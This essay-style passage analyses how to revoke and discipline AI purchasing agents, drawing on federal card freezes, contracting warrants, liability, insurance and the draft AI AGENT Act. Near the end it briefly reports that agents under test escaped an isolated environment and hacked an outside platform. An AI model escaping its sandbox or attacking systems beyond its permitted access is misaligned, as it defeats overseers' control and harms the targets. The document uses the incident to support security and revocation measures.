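Executive Order 14222, signed on February 26, then told agencies to treat all employees' credit cards as frozen for 30 days. It exempted disaster relief and other services that an agency head considered critical. Agency heads could add exceptions after consulting their agency's DOGE lead.

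The freeze interrupted ordinary work. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health, for example, reported trouble getting routine laboratory supplies. By May, DOGE had counted roughly half a million deactivated cards, which it described as unused or unneeded. That count is weak evidence of how much waste the closures prevented, since no one was buying anything with the unused cards.

A blanket freeze is a crude response to occasional misuse. GAO's 2017 audit found that about 2% of sampled micro-purchases were improper. If the share was the same in 2025, that year's freeze blocked about 49 proper purchases for each improper one. A blanket freeze makes more sense when nobody can tell which cards are compromised, because the alternative is to leave them all working.

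### Revoking an AI agent's credentials

The firm's agent may have a signing key, a payment token, cards saved in shop accounts and an email address. Several companies honor these, and they won't all stop at the same moment. A sensible order for the owner would be:

1. Set the agent's remaining budget in the firm's ledger to zero, so that it can't reserve money.
2. Ask the card issuer or wallet to block its payment token.
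3. Revoke its key and its access to shop accounts, including those of any sub-agents.
4. Stop it from sending email, and tell regular suppliers that it can no longer order.
5. List its unfinished purchases and decide what to do with each.

The firm changes the ledger first because it controls the ledger and can change it in seconds. Blocking the token should also stop new card charges quickly, since merchants normally ask the issuer to authorize them. But a merchant may still collect money for a charge authorized before the block. Some merchants also receive replacement card details automatically, so a new card number may not end a subscription.

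A signed mandate has the same weakness as a paper certificate. The signature remains mathematically valid after the owner revokes the mandate, so a company that checks only the signature will keep accepting the mandate until it expires. The alternatives are to check a current list of revoked credentials before every purchase or to use credentials that expire quickly. The table shows the delay before a revocation takes effect if companies rely on expiry alone and the owner revokes at a random moment.

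| Credential lasts | Longest delay | Average delay | Renewals in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1 |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 30 |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 720 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2,880 |

Software can handle thousands of renewals, but an outage during any one of them could stop the agent from buying. Hourly renewal seems a reasonable compromise for office supplies.

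The possible loss during the delay depends on how fast the agent buys. Let:

- r be the number of purchases it can make per hour
- p be the average price
- t be the delay in hours
- B be the budget that still limits its purchases

The loss before revocation takes effect is at most the number of orders the agent can place in that time multiplied by the amount of each order, or the remaining budget if that is smaller. An agent that can place ten $180 orders an hour could spend $3,600 in two hours. If the wallet tracks total spending and only $1,000 of the budget remains, the agent can spend no more than $1,000. Budgets therefore matter most when revocation is slow.

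Email orders need separate attention because they don't involve a key or token. Even after the firm revokes every credential, apparent authority could oblige it to pay its regular print shop for a new order, unless it has told the shop that the agent can no longer buy.

#### Purchases already in progress

Revocation applies only to future actions, as it does for a contracting officer, so the firm still owes for orders that sellers have accepted. The owner can withdraw an order that the seller hasn't accepted, and can try to cancel the rest. The firm should keep money reserved for orders whose outcome is unknown.

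Stopping the agent completely can create new costs. If the agent was going to cancel a free trial before the paid plan began, and the owner disables it the day before the deadline, the firm may end up with a subscription. It would be better to let the agent keep flagging deadlines, or cancel purchases from a list that a person has approved. The Air Force's zero-dollar warrant, which covers only administrative actions that involve no money, is a fair model. If an attacker controls the agent, it should lose this limited authority too, and a person should take over its list.

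### A faulty update

When an Air Force officer loses proficiency, the appointing official can suspend one warrant, but a bad model update can affect every firm that uses the agent. Suppose an update reaches 100,000 firms and causes the agent to misread pack sizes, wasting $40 a day at each. If the provider takes three days to notice, its customers lose $12 million in total. Each firm loses only $120, so few owners would see anything alarming in their accounts.

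The provider could limit the damage by giving the update to 1% of customers first. With the same three-day delay, the loss would be $120,000. The error would be harder to spot in a smaller sample, so the provider would need to compare returns and corrections at those firms with those at other customers, rather than wait for complaints.

Once it finds the fault, the provider can usually act faster than 100,000 owners could. It could restore the old version, or require human approval for every purchase until it has a fix. Shutting down all buying would have the same main problem as the card freeze, because it would stop the clinic that needs gloves as well as the office that has too much toner. If the fault affects only pack sizes, suspending bulk orders may be enough. Any new version would need the retesting that should follow every model update.

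A firm can also lose access to the model its agent runs on for reasons unrelated to purchasing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on July 1. Until then, a firm that depended on either would have needed another model or a person who still knew how to place orders.

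### What an official can lose

Taking away an official's warrant prevents further bad contracts, and the risk of losing pay, promotions or their jobs gives officials reason to avoid making them in the first place. Contracting officer's representatives also risk personal liability.

Certifying officers, who vouch for payments before the government makes them, face a stricter rule. Under section 3528 of title 31 of the US Code, they are responsible for the facts they certify and for the payment's legality, and they must repay the government for illegal or incorrect payments. An officer who certifies a $9,000 invoice for a repair that never happened may have to repay the $9,000.

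Under the same law, GAO can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. It can also excuse a payment when the government incurred the obligation in good faith and received something of value, and no law specifically prohibited the payment. An officer in doubt can request a decision before certifying.

The Antideficiency Act adds discipline, including suspension without pay and removal, for people who obligate or spend more than is available. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

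No one is known to have been prosecuted under the Act, though agencies report violations nearly every year. One reason is that in most of the reports for fiscal year 2025, the agency found no knowing or willful violation, which rules out the crime. The government does not appear to publish totals for warrants terminated for cause or for certifying officers who had to repay money, so it is hard to say how often these lesser sanctions are imposed.

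Being named in a report probably does more than the threat of prison to keep most officials careful. OMB requires reports of violations to name the responsible employee, which is unpleasant for someone with a career in government even if no punishment follows.

The threat of losing a salary, a career or personal assets doesn't work directly on an AI agent, which has none of them. The firm could tell the agent that overspending will lead to termination, but the agent may misread or ignore that warning like any other instruction. Shutting the agent down stops its purchases but doesn't compensate the firm, and the same model will go on buying for other customers unless the provider changes it.

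### Provider liability

The provider has money and a reputation at stake, so making it pay for the agent's mistakes would give it a reason to fix them. This incentive is weak if few customers claim. Suppose a $2 million fix would prevent 100,000 mistakes that cost customers $50 each. The fix is worthwhile because it would save customers $5 million. But if only one customer in ten makes a claim, the provider expects to pay $500,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone.

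Automatic refunds would help because the provider could identify affected purchases from its own records without waiting for claims. A regulator could also impose a penalty based on the number of people harmed.

Congress may impose a broader duty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were seeking a duty of care for AI companies. Depending on its wording, this duty could make it easier to sue a provider that released a careless update. The draft bill would also override state AI laws, which could remove other grounds for a claim.

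### Insurance and bonds

A provider could buy insurance that pays customers when its agent exceeds a limit. It could also post a bond, under which another company guarantees payment and then recovers the money from the provider. Either would protect customers if a small provider went bankrupt. An insurer might charge less for agents with good records, or refuse to cover agents that can spend without a hard limit.

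The federal government required bonds for many of its own employees until 1972, when Congress ended the practice and left the government to carry the risk itself. That made sense because the government is large enough to absorb the occasional theft or error, but a start-up that supplies AI agents may not be.

The main obstacle to insuring against agents' mistakes is that many can happen at once. Suppose 100,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1,400. If the losses are independent, an insurer should expect about 1,000 claims a year, costing $1.4 million, with a standard deviation of about $44,000. If instead there is a 1% chance per year that one faulty update causes the loss at every firm, the expected cost is still $1.4 million, but the insurer would owe $140 million in the year it happens.

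An insurer could cap its total payout, but the cap would limit payments in the year when customers most needed them. It could instead require staged updates and a tested way to reverse them, which would reduce the size of a disaster. This seems more promising because it would also help uninsured firms.

### The AI AGENT Act

Registration works more like a warrant, since a provider that breaks the rules can lose permission to operate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in July 2026, would create such a system for AI agents that use large online platforms. It would require the platforms to let users delegate access to an outside agent, and in exchange would impose duties on the agents and, in effect, their providers. Users could not waive these duties, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes as "fiduciary-style," meaning that they resemble those of a trustee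 or financial adviser.

Sen. Mark Warner's office released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June. The table applies the draft's wording to the ten-person firm.

| Duty | What the June draft requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations | It may not buy $1,400 flights when the owner has told it to ask first |
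| Care | The agent must use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | It should notice that a printer quoted a price per hundred brochures instead of per thousand |
| Records | The agent must record its actions in real time and give the records to the user on request | The owner can see what it ordered and when |
| No redelegation without consent | The agent needs express, specific and revocable permission to pass authority to another company's agent, which then has the same duties | It can't let a travel company's agent book for the firm without permission |

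The loyalty duty would cover some mistakes that a spending limit misses, such as booking a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, because it applies to reasonable expectations as well as instructions. It would also restrict agents that favor sellers who pay the provider, though it would not ban such payments. The draft would potentially allow affiliate links as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

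The records duty doesn't cover records that the user has told the agent to delete. An employee who used the firm's agent for a personal purchase could try to remove the evidence, so the firm should keep its own copy of the records. The redelegation rule requires consent but doesn't require the second agent's limits to be narrower than the first's, so a firm would have to set narrower limits itself.

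#### Registration and loss of access

Under the draft, a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the platforms' required interfaces. A person or firm running its own agent would also count as a provider. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the preceding year, so the rules would cover the biggest online shops but not a neighborhood print shop.

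The FTC could accept a provider's self-attestation that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The wording seems to allow an agent to start buying before anyone has evaluated it, unless the FTC's rules prevented this. The Air Force, by contrast, requires qualification before it grants authority.

Certification would create a presumption, rebuttable with evidence, that the provider complied with its duties. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could still get all of it from the industry as a whole.

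The draft contains several ways to withdraw access:

- Users would get an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and communicate this promptly to the platform. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for doing so in real time.
- Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose users had revoked consent.
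- Platforms could also deny access to agents that failed reasonable security standards. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, a figure still in brackets in the draft, and the platform could keep the agent out meanwhile. The provider could appeal to the FTC.
- The FTC could deregister a provider that violated the duties or whose agents did.

The sponsor and the press describe deregistration differently. Warner's office says only registered agents could access large platforms. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove violators from its list but could not bar platforms from using them. The draft partly supports both accounts, because it makes registration a condition for using the required interfaces but provides only that a platform "may" deny access to an unregistered provider's agent.

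Deregistration would also apply to the whole provider. It could be a serious threat to a small company with one bad agent. But if a company's agents served millions of people, deregistration, like the card freeze, would cut off customers who had no complaints, so the FTC might hesitate to use it. A power to suspend one version of an agent, or to stop it from buying on its own, would be easier to use and so perhaps a better deterrent. The draft doesn't expressly provide such a power, although the FTC's rules might.

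Fines would give the FTC a less drastic option. The agency would treat each affected user as a separate violation, and in 2025 the maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking a comparable FTC rule was more than $50,000 per violation. At that rate, a fault that harmed 100 users could in principle cost a provider over $5 million, even if none of them sued. This would partly solve the problem of small losses that go unclaimed.

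#### Status and objections

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026. The official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked a different AI safety bill of Warner's in late September. At the time, Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. If the AI AGENT Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

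Davis Wright Tremaine notes that even if the bill passed, it would not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The June draft would postpone these questions by having several agencies form a working group to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could yet enforce the duties reliably. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that there are no dependable records of why an agent acted. A log can show that the agent chose the more expensive printer, but not whether it favored a paying seller or misjudged what the user wanted. Goodman still sees value in requirements that push the technology forward, if the institutions behind them are strong enough. On this view, the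 records duty seems useful even now, because a list of actions is enough to establish many breaches, such as buying the flights without asking.

Goodman also worries about the FTC itself. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. An agency under closer presidential control might be lenient with a favored provider or threaten to deregister a disfavored one. The draft's independent certifiers and public reports on denied access would offer some protection, but the FTC would choose the certifiers and decide the appeals.

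The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that requiring platforms to admit outside agents might give attackers more ways in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firm cites the incident as a reason for security standards and a power to revoke access. But those agents didn't enter through an approved interface, and deregistering their provider would not have stopped them. Registration can discipline a company that wants to keep its customers' access to large shops, but shops still need their own security to keep out agents that ignore the rules.
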